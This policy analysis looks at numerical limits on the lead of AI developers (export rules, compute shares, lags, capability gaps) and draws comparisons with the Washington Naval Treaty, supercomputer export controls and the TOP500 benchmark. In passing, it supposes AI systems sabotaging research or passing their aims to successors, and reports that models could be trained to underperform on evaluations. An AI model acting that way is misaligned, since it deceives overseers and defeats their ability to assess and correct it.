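In January 2025, the US government issued a rule that compared some developers' models with those of others. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export the weights (parameters) of the most advanced closed models, which are models whose weights the developer does not publish. The limit started at 10^26 FLOP but could rise because, as ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains, the rule did not cover a model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published one. The effective limit was therefore the larger of 10^26 FLOP and the compute used to train that published model.

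A second relative limit applied to closed models that developers built by training an open model further. According to the National Law Review, these were exempt unless the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the training compute of the most advanced open model, whichever was higher. The 25% figure applied only when the most advanced open model had used more than 10^26 operations.

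Suppose C publishes its weights while A and B keep theirs closed. C's model was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, so the fixed limit applies, and A and B both need licences. If C then publishes a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, B's model becomes exempt. This makes sense for export controls, because blocking exports of B's model achieves little when anyone can download one trained with more compute. But a single competitor can also raise the limit for everyone by publishing a model trained with enough compute, even if it performs badly.

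The rule could also be difficult to apply, because a company had to compare its own training compute with that of another developer's model. The company could classify its own model using government guidance or technical opinions, or ask the Bureau to classify it.

The Framework was meant to protect the American lead in AI, so its relative limit had the opposite purpose to a parity threshold. It restricted the export of closed models that were ahead of the open ones, but it did not stop anyone from building better models. A parity rule could use the same comparison to restrict training instead. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the Bureau announced that it would rescind the Framework, told its officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement.

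### Shares of each developer's compute

The Framework also limited where some companies could put their chips. According to AGORA's unofficial copy of the text, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), companies from the United States and its close allies could apply for a special status that made it easier to build data centres abroad. In exchange, they could place no more than 25% of their total AI computing power outside that group of countries, and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. The calculation included parent companies and subsidiaries, and companies had to report their chips twice a year.

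A limit can also apply to the share of compute that developers use for a given purpose. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring leading companies to use at least 70% of their compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Independent auditors with access similar to a senior employee's would check the figures. To close a loophole, companies would agree not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data from others.

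The requirement to publish safety research means that an auditor doesn't have to separate safety work from capability work, which would be hard because much research improves both. A company could still use the safety allowance to improve its models, but it would have to publish the code and results, so it would be paying for work that benefits its competitors. Too much openness might make companies keep their best models out of the research, so the AI Futures Project would start with a safety minimum of about 5%, allow some secrets, and raise the minimum if the system worked.

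These minimums would restrict Anthropic more than OpenAI, because Anthropic devotes a larger share of its compute to research. Each company would have 30% of its compute for all research, including safety research. The rule would remove the advantage of devoting a larger share of compute to research, but not the advantage of owning more compute. If developer A has 2.5 times as much compute as developer B, then 5% of A's compute is still 2.5 times as much as 5% of B's.

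The rule would delay A's new run without prohibiting it. If the run would normally take three months on a quarter of A's chips, it would take 15 months on 5% of them, with nothing left for experiments. But A's stock of chips would keep growing. If it grew at OpenAI's rate of about fourfold a year, 5% of it would equal half of today's stock after about 20 months. A fixed percentage would therefore slow progress only temporarily.

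The AI Futures Project raises another objection to its own proposal, which is that fixed percentages add most of the extra time while models are still fairly weak. It would prefer a longer delay later, once AI systems are doing much of the research, and would use measurements of capability to adjust the percentages. Its preferred system would instead limit the risk that each company creates, as estimated by independent assessors, but that depends on the assessors being competent and resisting pressure. Limits on compute shares are easier to check, and they apply to every leading company alike, which makes it harder for a government to use them against a company it dislikes.

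### A lag in months

A lag limit would require the second developer to be no more than, say, 12 months behind the first. This is easier to understand than a ratio of FLOP, and it stays meaningful as training runs grow. But B's 7-month lag is only a forecast, and it becomes 12 months if B's compute grows 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold.

A regulator could instead measure how long ago A passed B's current level. People can check this date, but it can be misleading because compute rises in jumps from one model to the next. Suppose A's best model before its 5 × 10^26 FLOP run used 10^26 FLOP, and B's best model used 2 × 10^26. B is ahead until A finishes the larger run. One day later, A has led for one day by the calendar but for 7 months by the formula. Regulators would have to specify which measure the rule uses.

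The AI Futures Project suggests a different rule based on months. Companies could use an AI system for AI research only if it had finished training at least a set time earlier, perhaps nine months. This sets a minimum age for the tools that researchers use, and any effect on the gap between companies is indirect. A could sell its new model at once, but its researchers would have to work with older models for nine months. This would slow A in extending its lead.

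This rule has little effect if AI contributes little to research, so even people who doubt that AI will speed up its own development might accept it. The effect grows if newer models become much more useful to researchers. The rule would also delay when an AI system could sabotage research or pass on its own aims to its successor. But auditors would have to decide which uses count as AI research, and the AI Futures Project thinks they would need some practice.

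A limit on the lag between developers allows larger gaps in compute as progress speeds up. If compute grows fivefold a year, a 12-month limit allows the leader five times the follower's compute, and if it grows tenfold, ten times. If its supporters fear that AI will improve very fast, the limit would loosen just when they wanted it to be strict.

### A gap on a capability index

A rule could instead limit the leader's advantage in points on a capability index, which is closer to what most people worry about. The frontier usually gains 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, so B's 7-month lag corresponds to about 8 points and C's 19-month lag to about 22. After A's new run, B would be 20 points behind. These conversions assume that all three developers have equally good methods. If B used its compute 2.5 times as efficiently as A, the gap in points between them would have been zero before the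 new run.

But developers learn a model's score only after they have trained it. MIRI chose a limit in FLOP because by the time anyone measures a dangerous capability, it may be too late to contain it. Under a parity rule based on scores, A would discover that it was 20 points ahead only after paying for the training run. The regulator could then restrict the model's use, but it could not undo the training.

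Developers would also have reasons to manipulate the scores. The AI Futures Project warns that a company could train its models to perform badly on tests in order to avoid stricter limits. It thinks that auditors could usually detect this by training the models further on the tested tasks. Under a parity rule, both sides would benefit from low scores, because A would want its lead to look small, while B would want it to look large if that forced A to wait. Auditors would have to test unreleased models too, or A could keep its best model for internal use and appear to be level with B. (Whether an index can measure the gap accurately enough is a separate problem.)

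### What should follow a breach?

The table applies each form of limit to the example, using invented limits of three times the compute, 12 months and 10 points. It assumes that C publishes its weights and that the bans and duties take effect before A's new run.

| Form of limit | Before A's new run | After, or when A plans it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban above 10^24 FLOP | All existing models stay in use | A may not start |
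| Duties above 10^25 FLOP | A, B and C covered | No change |
| Duties from one tenth of the largest run | A and B covered | B exactly on the line |
| Export licence above the best open model or 10^26 FLOP | A and B need licences | No change |
| At most 5% of compute for capability research | No limit on the gap | A may proceed, slowly |
| At most 3 times the next developer's compute | Within the limit, at 2.5 times | Breach, at 10 times |
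| Next developer at most 12 months behind | Within the limit, at 7 months | Breach, at 17 months |
| Next developer at most 10 points behind | Within the limit, at 8 points | Breach, at 20 points |

Only the last three rules depend on the gap between A and B. Each is breached as soon as A pulls ahead, and B can prevent this only by training a larger model, so it would make little sense to penalise B.

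One way to write the threefold limit is to let A train its new model only after B has completed a run of about 6.7 × 10^26 FLOP. B would need 9 months to reach that size at fivefold annual growth, or 16 months at 2.5-fold growth. This rule would give B a veto, because A could not proceed if B ran short of money or postponed its next model on purpose. The restriction could expire after a fixed time, but then the limit would stop working whenever B fell far enough behind.

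Helping B would narrow the gap without slowing A. A could rent B the chips it used for its new run, which could complete the run B needs in a third of the time, or it could share its methods or the model itself. But the help satisfies the rule only if it changes the quantity the rule limits. If A gives B a copy of its model, the gap in capability disappears, but B's own largest training run is still a tenth of A's, so the two companies would still be in breach of a rule written in FLOP.

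Sharing also puts a powerful model in more hands. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because the Chinese companies would have weaker models to imitate and steal. If B also had A's best model, a thief could steal it from either company.

The mildest response would be to require A to notify a regulator before a training run that took it more than three times ahead of B. The regulator could then examine the plans or test the model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* similarly holds that compute should trigger closer scrutiny rather than determine the outcome by itself. If the estimate were mistaken, an unnecessary report would also do less harm than a halted training run. But reporting alone would not change the gap.

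A law could combine these responses in tiers. A developer would have to file a report at three times the next developer's compute, undergo independent testing at five times and wait at ten times. A's new run would take A from 2.5 to 10 times, reaching all three limits at once, so the duties would have to apply to planned runs.

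## Have limits on a technological gap been set in numbers before?

Governments have set numerical limits on a technological gap at least twice, for opposite purposes. In 1922, five naval powers agreed to limits on the relative sizes of their battle fleets. From 1984, the United States and Japan limited the speed of computers their companies could freely export, to keep rivals such as the Soviet Union behind.

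### Five navies in fixed proportions

The Washington Naval Treaty is the closest historical match to a parity threshold. The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed it to end a costly race to build capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. The official text, His Majesty's Stationery Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), lists the ships each power could keep and limits the total weight of their replacements. It also limits aircraft carriers.

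| Power | Capital ships kept, tons | Limit after replacement, tons | Share of US limit | Carrier limit, tons | Share of US limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 500,650 | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 | 100% |
| British Empire | 580,450 | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 301,320 | 315,000 | 60% | 81,000 | 60% |
| France | about 217,700 | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 | 44% |
| Italy | about 179,900 | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 | 44% |

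The tonnage limits for capital ships were enough for 15, 15, 9, 5 and 5 ships of the maximum size, 35,000 tons. The United States and Britain would eventually have equal fleets, but Britain started with 16% more tonnage, and under the replacement schedule they would not each have 15 modern ships until 1942. With a few exceptions, no power could start a new capital ship for ten years, and after that it could build only to replace old ones. The United States had to give up 28 ships, including 13 still under construction.

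To compare fleets by weight, the powers defined a ship's "standard displacement" as its weight when ready for sea, with its crew, weapons, ammunition and stores, but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. Leaving out fuel helped navies that had to cross oceans, because their ships needed much more of it. The naval history blog Naval Gazing (2018) points out that no ship was ever in this condition, but describes the definition as a useful compromise. It says an American ship would still have been weaker than an Italian one of the same standard displacement, though less so than if fuel had counted.

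The common unit applied only to new ships. Existing ships kept the ratings their own navies had given them, so the starting totals were not strictly comparable. Each power could also add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines to each old ship. The 18 American ships could therefore gain up to 54,000 tons, a tenth of the country's limit.

Equal tonnage did not mean equal strength either. The treaty limited guns to a calibre of 16 inches, because a navy could otherwise have put heavier guns on a ship of the same weight. A fleet also fights better near its bases, so the United States, Britain and Japan agreed not to strengthen fortifications on many of their Pacific islands.

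### How the navies built around the limits

The treaty set no total for cruisers, destroyers or submarines, though none could exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than 8 inches. The naval race therefore moved to cruisers, many of which were built up to both limits. At a conference in Geneva in 1927, the United States, Britain and Japan failed to agree on limits for these smaller ships.

France and Italy did not attend. France had already objected to any wider use of the ratios when it ratified the treaty in 1923, declaring that they did not reflect the relative importance of each country's maritime interests and could not apply to other types of ship. This is a political problem for any parity threshold, because a country that accepts a lower limit on one weapon may still refuse to be ranked below other countries.

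In 1930, a treaty signed in London added limits on smaller warships, closing a gap in coverage that had lasted eight years. The treaty text, in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, extended standard displacement to all surface warships and gave submarines a separate definition, which also excluded lubricating oil, fresh water and ballast water.

The navies also used an exception that let each of them convert two ships due for scrapping into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons. The United States converted the unfinished battlecruisers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. The treaty thus shifted some shipbuilding from capital ships, which it restricted most, to carriers, a newer weapon.

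Some countries cheated. The treaty required each power to report the weight and main dimensions of its new capital ships and carriers, but it did not provide for inspectors. Naval Gazing calls the cheating extensive and describes Japan's Mogami-class cruisers as probably the worst violators of the tonnage limit.

Any power could ask for a conference if a change in circumstances affected its security. The United States also had to call one after about eight years to consider new technology. That interval may have been short enough for battleships, which took about three years to build and were supposed to serve for 20. If the largest AI training run grew fivefold each year, it would be almost 400,000 times as large after eight years.

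Under the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, if one power withdrew, the treaty ended for all five. Japan gave the required two years' notice in December 1934, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. A replacement treaty signed that year by Britain, France and the United States had no fleet ratios. It lowered the limit on battleship guns to 14 inches, but allowed 16 inches if any of the 1922 powers failed to accept the lower figure. A parity threshold could include a similar clause so that its members aren't held back while an outsider moves ahead.

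### The limit on supercomputers

Western countries had restricted exports of computers to communist states since the 1940s. By the early 1980s Japan had begun to compete with American makers of the fastest computers, and in 1984 the two governments agreed to regulate exports of these machines together. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study for the US government, traces how the definition of a supercomputer changed over the next ten years.

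| Date | Level at which special controls began |
|---|---|
| From 1984 | 100 million FLOP/s, applied informally |
| December 1988 | 160 million FLOP/s, proposed |
| January 1990 | 100, 150 or 300 million FLOP/s, proposed, mainly depending on the destination |
| June 1991 | 195 MTOPS |
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS |

MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, is the unit of composite theoretical performance (CTP). To calculate CTP, an exporter took the maximum theoretical calculation speed of each part of a computer, adjusted it for the length of the numbers, and combined the results. One MTOPS is roughly a million FLOP/s, but CTP also counts operations that are not floating-point.

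CTP was fairly easy to apply because it could be calculated from the hardware alone. But it left out memory and took little account of the connections between processors, so computers with the same rating could differ greatly in what they could do. An Intel Paragon, which had many processors working in parallel, reached only 40–50% of its top speed when turning radar data into images. Machines of this type reached about 10% of their top speed when processing data from underwater listening equipment.

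The limit rose almost eightfold between 1991 and 1994, and the US government had wanted to raise it further, to 2,000 MTOPS. It reached 7,000 MTOPS in 1996 for civilian buyers in countries such as Russia and China, and 190,000 in 2002. It rose mainly because ordinary computers kept catching up with it. Factories in many countries made millions of personal computers, which nobody could track, and the United States freed the first of them from control in 1985. By the early 1990s, makers of office workstations found that the rules treated them as supercomputer companies.

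Buyers could also assemble a fast computer after the sale, by adding processors to some machines sold below the limit or by connecting many small computers in a network. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (Fergusson, 2006), a report for the US Congress, counted clusters of easily available workstations or personal computers as high-performance computers. But clusters did not suit some military uses, which needed an immediate answer from a large amount of data or a computer small enough to fit in an aircraft.

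Officials reviewed the limit too rarely to keep up with the technology, and usually only after a long dispute with industry. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) called fixed limits for supercomputers obsolete and suggested indexing them, an early version of a threshold tied to the frontier. The appendix did not represent the main panel's views.

### Looking for a level that works

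Goodman and colleagues wanted to replace this bargaining with a method that anyone could repeat. They argued that a limit makes sense only if some important military uses need very fast computers, hostile countries have the skill to pursue those uses, and governments can control the computers. They looked for a range of speeds in which all three conditions held.

1. **Find the lower bound.** This was the speed of the fastest computer that a hostile country could get anyway, either by making it or by buying a model too common to control. They assumed that a new model became uncontrollable two years after its launch. For mid-1995, the result was about 4,200 MTOPS.
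2. **Find what sensitive uses need.** They interviewed people who did the work and asked for the smallest computer that would be good enough, then looked up its CTP. They combined these answers with military data on about 600 research, design and testing projects.
3. **Set the limit between the two.** The first large group of uses above the lower bound began at about 7,000 MTOPS and included radar imaging and the development of underwater sensors. A second group, which included military weather forecasting, began at about 10,000.

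A limit anywhere between 4,200 and 7,000 MTOPS would therefore have protected almost the same uses. A government could choose the low end to control as much as it could, or the high end to spare exporters unnecessary paperwork.

Goodman and colleagues did not expect the range to last. They expected the lower bound to reach about 7,600 MTOPS in 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. On those figures, controls would start to fail for the first group within about two years and for the second by 2000. Better software would also reduce the computing power that each use required. Goodman and colleagues recommended a review at least once a year.

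The range disappears if uncontrollable computers become fast enough for every sensitive use, or if the fastest machines are so little ahead of ordinary ones that there is no room for a limit between them. In either case no limit works, because one below the lower bound burdens sellers without stopping buyers, and one above the upper bound allows the uses it was supposed to prevent. Goodman and colleagues concluded that governments would then have to question whether to keep the controls at all. They also suggested preserving an advantage in other ways, such as giving American users earlier access to new machines.

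Even in 1995, they found that basic nuclear weapons design and codebreaking no longer justified the policy, since both could be done on computers whose spread no one could control. The remaining limits were still useful because a hostile country that had to spend more time and money to get the same result was at a disadvantage.

*Building on the Basics* provided much of the basis for changes that President Bill Clinton announced in October 1995. Its method may not work well for AI, because it requires a list of dangerous uses and the computing power each one needs. Military engineers could give those figures from experience, but nobody can yet give them for AI. A regulator could therefore estimate the lower bound but not the upper one.

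### A new unit for supercomputers

In April 2006, the United States replaced CTP with adjusted peak performance (APP). According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), CTP had come to overrate computers built from ordinary processors. It had also become so hard to calculate that experts disagreed about the right value. For a computer with n processors, the new formula is

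APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ.

R is a processor's top speed in trillions of FLOP/s, counting only additions and multiplications on numbers at least 64 bits long. W is a weight of 0.9 for vector processors, which specialise in operations on long rows of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT), and the limit was initially 0.75 WT.

One of the Bureau's examples uses an AMD processor that runs at 2.6 billion cycles per second and completes two operations per cycle. Its speed is 0.0052 trillion FLOP/s, so its APP is 0.3 × 0.0052 = 0.00156 WT. A Cray XT3 supercomputer with 4,096 of these processors scores 6.39 WT, more than eight times the limit.

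The score is far lower if a buyer connects the same processors with ordinary Ethernet cables. The rules did not add up computers joined by standard networks, so a cluster of any size scored the same as one of its computers. With four processors in each computer, the whole cluster scores 0.00624 WT, less than 1% of the limit and about a thousandth of the Cray's score. With this rule, governments accepted that they could not control clusters of common parts, but the official figure therefore could not measure how much computing power a country had.

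APP is also a poor measure of AI chips, because developers train most models using numbers of 16 bits or fewer. A chip that cannot process 64-bit numbers scores zero, however fast it trains a model. APP is still used for general-purpose processors, and AMD (2026) publishes APP values for its server chips.

### From a limited lead to the largest possible one

For most of this period, the United States aimed only to stay "a couple of generations ahead" of its rivals, a policy that Sullivan (2022) described as a "sliding scale" in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*. He said this was no longer enough for technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, where "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

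This changed the purpose of revising a limit. A limit meant to preserve a two-generation lead can rise each time a new generation appears. But if the aim is the largest possible lead, a fixed limit works better than a rising one, because the gap widens as American chips improve. Under Sullivan's aim, no gap is large enough, which makes it the opposite of a parity threshold.

Three weeks later, in October 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence only if it reached two limits. The first was a processing performance of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on. Nvidia's A100 just exceeded this, at 312 × 16 = 4,992. The second was a rate of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia kept the A100's processing speed,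 lowered its data rate to 400 and sold the result in China as the A800. In October 2023, the government dropped the data rate limit and restricted the A800 as well.

President Donald Trump partly reversed the policy in December 2025 by agreeing to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200's processing performance is about 16,000, more than three times the 2022 limit. From January 2026, officials considered applications case by case and capped shipments to China and Macau at 50% of the quantity shipped for use in the United States, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

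The 50% cap is an actual ratio between two countries, but it preserves a gap rather than limiting one. It is also a poor measure of their relative computing power, because it compares shipments of certain chips and leaves out newer American chips and China's own.

In practice, China restricted the trade more than the American cap did. Its government held back imports to encourage companies to buy domestic chips, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026. That is almost as much computing capacity as Epoch AI estimated for all of SpaceXAI at the end of 2025. Nvidia announced that month, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping the chips to China.

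Chinese companies could also rent chips they were not allowed to buy, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia* explains. A rule released on 16 November 2026 addresses this. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies based in China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. The rule also formally rescinds the Diffusion Framework.

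Twelve million units is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Running at top speed on 16-bit numbers, these chips could perform about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, roughly a twentieth of the compute used to train Grok 4. A customer could exceed that total by training for longer than a year.

Unlike the 2006 formula, the 2026 rule adds up the capacity of linked data centres, including ones with only a digital connection, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing its chips between buildings. A customer might still rent 700 chips from each of several unrelated operators. To notice this, someone would have to add up the customer's contracts with all of them, and each operator may know only its own.

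## How does the TOP500 measure progress, and what did it show?

Export officials had to keep redefining "supercomputer" as ordinary machines caught up. The TOP500 avoids this problem by always having 500 places, so the speed needed to qualify rises as computers improve.

### From counting machines to measuring them

The TOP500's benchmark is older than the list and comes from Linpack, a collection of programs from the late 1970s for solving systems of linear equations. An appendix to Linpack's 1979 manual showed how long 23 common computers took to solve a system of 100 equations, so that users could estimate the time for their own problems. The computer scientist Jack Dongarra introduced this benchmark, and the table later grew to hundreds of computers, "more as a hobby than anything else", according to Netlib's *Frequently Asked Questions on the Linpack Benchmark and Top500*.

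At a conference he had started in 1986, Hans Meuer of the University of Mannheim presented figures on how many supercomputers there were, where they were and who made them. These counts were useful while a supercomputer meant a large vector machine from one of a few companies, such as Cray or Fujitsu. By the end of the 1980s, companies were also selling small vector machines and machines with many processors working in parallel. A count gave the smallest machine the same weight as the largest, and Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues (2015) recall in *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* that it no longer produced meaningful data.

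After two years of experiments, Meuer and his colleague Erich Strohmaier decided to rank a fixed number of machines by measured speed. They chose 500 because earlier studies had shown they could find at least that many. They presented the first list in Mannheim in June 1993 and made a second that November out of curiosity. The changes between the two lists convinced them to continue.

The TOP500's creators insisted on measurements because some advertised speeds belonged to machines that did not work reliably or did not exist. They chose Linpack mainly because results were already available for most of the machines, while a more realistic set of tests had results for at most 40%. Linpack also requires processors to exchange data as they work, so a loose collection of separate computers does badly on it.

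### How the test gives a speed

The version used for the list is High Performance Linpack (HPL). It gives the machine n equations with n unknowns and random coefficients, and almost every equation contains every unknown. The machine solves them by elimination, much as students do at school. It subtracts a multiple of the first equation from each of the others to remove the first unknown, then repeats this with the equations that remain. With k equations left, each round changes about k² coefficients, and each change takes one multiplication and one subtraction. The total is

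2(1² + 2² + … + n²) ≈ 2n³/3.

Finding the unknowns from the simplified equations adds about 2n² operations, which gives

speed = (2n³/3 + 2n²) / time.

HPL calculates the number of operations from this formula instead of counting them, so a machine using a method that needed only half the operations could finish in half the time and appear twice as fast. TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* therefore requires standard elimination in 64-bit arithmetic. It excludes Strassen's method, which multiplies matrices with fewer operations, and methods that find a rough answer at lower precision and then refine it.

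Everyone must use the same method, so the list measures progress in machines and in how well engineers use them, but leaves out progress in algorithms. A ranking of AI developers built this way would miss any gains from better methods.

A machine's owner can choose the problem size, n. The 1979 problem, with n = 100, takes about 690,000 operations, which today's fastest machine would finish in less than a trillionth of a second at full speed. Larger problems also give higher speeds, because the number of operations grows with n³ but the amount of data only with n², so the machine does more arithmetic for each number it moves. Netlib suggests a problem that fills about 80% of the memory.

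The highest speed a machine reaches is its Rmax, which determines its rank, and the problem size at which it does so is Nmax. Rpeak is the theoretical top speed, calculated from the number of processors, their clock rate and the operations they can complete in each cycle. The table compares the first machine to lead the list, the CM-5 at Los Alamos, with LineShine, which leads it now. The figures for the CM-5 come from TOP500's *CM-5/1024*, and the last three rows follow from the others. (A gigaflop/s is 10^9 FLOP/s.)

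| | CM-5, June 1993 | LineShine, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rmax | 59.7 gigaflop/s | 2.198 exaflop/s |
| Rpeak | 131 gigaflop/s | 2.736 exaflop/s |
| Nmax | 52,224 | 37,647,359 |
| Rmax as a share of Rpeak | 46% | 80% |
| Operations | 9.5 × 10^13 | 3.6 × 10^22 |
| Running time | 27 minutes | 4.5 hours |

### LineShine's result, step by step

LineShine has 13,789,440 cores, the units in a processor that do the arithmetic. Each runs at 1.55 billion cycles per second and can complete 128 operations per cycle. Multiplying the three numbers gives its Rpeak of 2.736 exaflop/s.

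For the test itself, Dongarra (2026), in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*, gives n as 37,647,359. The equations then have n², or about 1.4 × 10^15, coefficients. At 8 bytes each they take up 11.3 petabytes (a petabyte is 10^15 bytes), about 87% of the machine's memory. Solving them takes 2n³/3 = 3.557 × 10^22 operations, and the 2n² term adds less than one part in ten million. LineShine finished in 16,181 seconds, so its speed was

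3.557 × 10^22 / 16,181 = 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

This is 80% of its theoretical top speed. The whole run used about 1/14,000 as many operations as training Grok 4, although AI developers mostly train with lower-precision numbers.

El Capitan, in second place, has an Rpeak of 2.821 exaflop/s, 3% higher than LineShine's. But it reached only 64% of that on HPL, or 1.809 exaflop/s, so LineShine's measured speed is 22% higher. The gap between rated and measured speed also matters when comparing AI developers, because Epoch AI's H100-equivalents are based on the rated speeds of chips, and two developers with equal stocks may get different amounts of useful work from them.

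### Who submits the results, and who checks them

Sites and manufacturers submit results to the list twice a year, and Dongarra collects the Linpack figures. The 2015 call for entries, published by R&D World (2015), required machines to be already installed and available for use over an extended period. It disqualified any machine built specifically for Linpack or mainly to rank high on the list. Prometeus, the company that operates the list, can remove an entry without giving a reason, according to TOP500.

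HPL checks its own answer by putting the solution back into the equations and comparing the remaining error with what rounding would cause. In a sample from SCC23 Benchmarking's *HPL rules and validation*, a machine solved 102,144 equations in 514.92 seconds and passed this check. Anyone can use the formula to calculate the reported speed of 1,380 gigaflop/s from those two numbers, but checking the running time requires access to the machine to repeat the test. Netlib says errors are bound to occur and encourages people to run the programs on their own machines and report discrepancies.

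These checks are designed for owners who want a high score. Under a parity threshold, the leader might want a low one, which is easy to get on HPL. The CM-5 ran at half its best speed with 24,064 equations instead of 52,224, so its owner could have halved its score by choosing a smaller problem and still produced a correct answer. A regulator would itself have to set the problem size or repeat the test.

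### Thirty-three years of results

This table gives the speeds in trillions of FLOP/s. The last column divides first place by last.

| List | First place | Last place | All 500 together | First ÷ last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1993 | 0.0597 | about 0.0004 | – | about 150 |
| June 2001 | 7.2 | 0.068 | 109 | 107 |
| June 2015 | 33,900 | 165 | 361,000 | 205 |
| June 2026 | 2,198,000 | 2,660 | 18,740,000 | 826 |
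| November 2026 | 2,198,000 | 2,857 | 19,570,000 | 769 |

The fastest system on the TOP500 in June 2026 was about 37 million times as fast as the fastest in June 1993, so the top speed grew by an average factor of 1.7 a year. At that rate, LineShine's lead over El Capitan equals between four and five months of progress. At the slower rate since 2015, a factor of about 1.46 a year, it equals about six months.

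The speed of the first-place machine is a poor guide to progress over a few years because it depends on a single system. In June 2002, Japan's Earth Simulator took the lead at 35.86 teraflop/s (a teraflop/s is 10^12 FLOP/s), almost five times the speed of the previous leader, and kept first place for five lists. China's Tianhe-2 later led six lists in a row, from June 2013 to November 2015, with its speed unchanged at 33.86 petaflop/s.

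The combined speed of all 500 machines changes more smoothly than the speed of the fastest one. According to R&D World, the total rose 32% between June 2014 and June 2015, from 274 to 361 petaflop/s, while the speed of the leader, Tianhe-2, did not change. Doubling Tianhe-2's speed in June 2015 would have raised the total by only 9%.

Even the total has become less steady as the largest machines have taken a bigger share of it. In June 2026, the top five had 39% of the combined speed. The total had grown by 3.75 exaflop/s in six months, and LineShine's speed alone equaled 59% of that increase. *An overview of the late 2024 supercomputing landscape in 6 charts* (Buntz, 2024) shows that the total more than doubled in 17 months, from 5.24 exaflop/s in June 2023 to 11.72 in November 2024. Over the next two years, it grew by only two-thirds. The speed of the last-place machine is less sensitive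 to any one system, but it describes the bottom of the list, which may develop differently from the top.

The gap between the first and last machines on the list has widened, both as a ratio of speeds and in time. In June 2001, the last machine ran at a speed that the leader had first passed about seven and a half years earlier. This lag was over nine and a half years by June 2015 and 15 years by June 2026. The last machine in 2026 was only slightly faster than China's Tianhe-1A, which led the list in November 2010.

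### Why growth slowed after 2008

Until 2008, speeds on the list grew 1.91-fold a year, according to Strohmaier and colleagues. Growth in the speed of the last-place system then slowed to 1.55-fold a year, and growth in the average speed slowed similarly from 2013. Over 11 years, speeds increase more than 1,000-fold at the old rate and a little over 100-fold at the new one.

Growth in the top system's performance also slowed. The record rose from one teraflop/s (ASCI Red, June 1997) to one petaflop/s (Roadrunner, June 2008) in 11 years. At that pace, the leader would have reached about one exaflop/s by June 2019. The leader then was Summit, which had entered the list a year earlier at 122 petaflop/s, only about 120 times Roadrunner's first result.

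An obvious possible explanation was that chips had stopped improving rapidly. To test this, Strohmaier and colleagues examined the new machines on each list, excluding those with vector processors or accelerators (extra chips, such as graphics processors, that speed up certain calculations). They compared the number of processors in each machine with the speed of each processor.

| | Speed per processor, yearly growth | Processors per machine, yearly growth | The two multiplied |
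|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2008 | 1.45× | 1.29× | 1.87× |
| After 2008 | 1.45× | 1.07× | 1.55× |

The products are close to the growth rates for the list as a whole. Processors had kept improving at about the same rate, because manufacturers put more cores on each one when individual cores stopped getting much faster. The main change was that the number of processors in new supercomputers grew more slowly. The comparison covers only conventional machines, so it does not show how much accelerators contributed. The list also leaves out prices, which could show whether buyers had run short of money.

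Owners were also replacing their machines less often. Until 2012, about 190 of the 500 machines were new on each list. In November 2015, six of the top ten dated from 2011 or 2012, an age that TOP500 called unprecedented. Growth had begun to recover by then, after three years of record lows.

### Did the trend mean anything outside Linpack?

Few scientists need to solve a dense system of 37 million equations, so growth on HPL might not have reflected growth in useful work. Strohmaier and colleagues checked this by comparing the speed of the top-ranked machine from 1993 to 2014 with the speeds of calculations that won the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for scientific calculations on supercomputers. The winning calculations' speeds grew 1.85-fold a year, and the top-ranked machine's speed grew 1.89-fold. On average, the winning calculations ran at about half the speed of the top-ranked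 machine, and this share fell only slightly over the period.

The correlation of 0.99 between the two series is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two quantities that grow exponentially for 20 years will be closely correlated. Their similar growth rates are more convincing. But in individual years the winner's speed ranged from 14% to 160% of the first-place system's, so HPL described the long-term trend much better than it predicted the speed of any one calculation.

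Strohmaier and colleagues edit the TOP500 and have an interest in defending it. But the results are public, and other researchers have used them to make their own projections or to rank the machines by energy efficiency. Since the task has stayed the same, anyone can check an old forecast against later lists.

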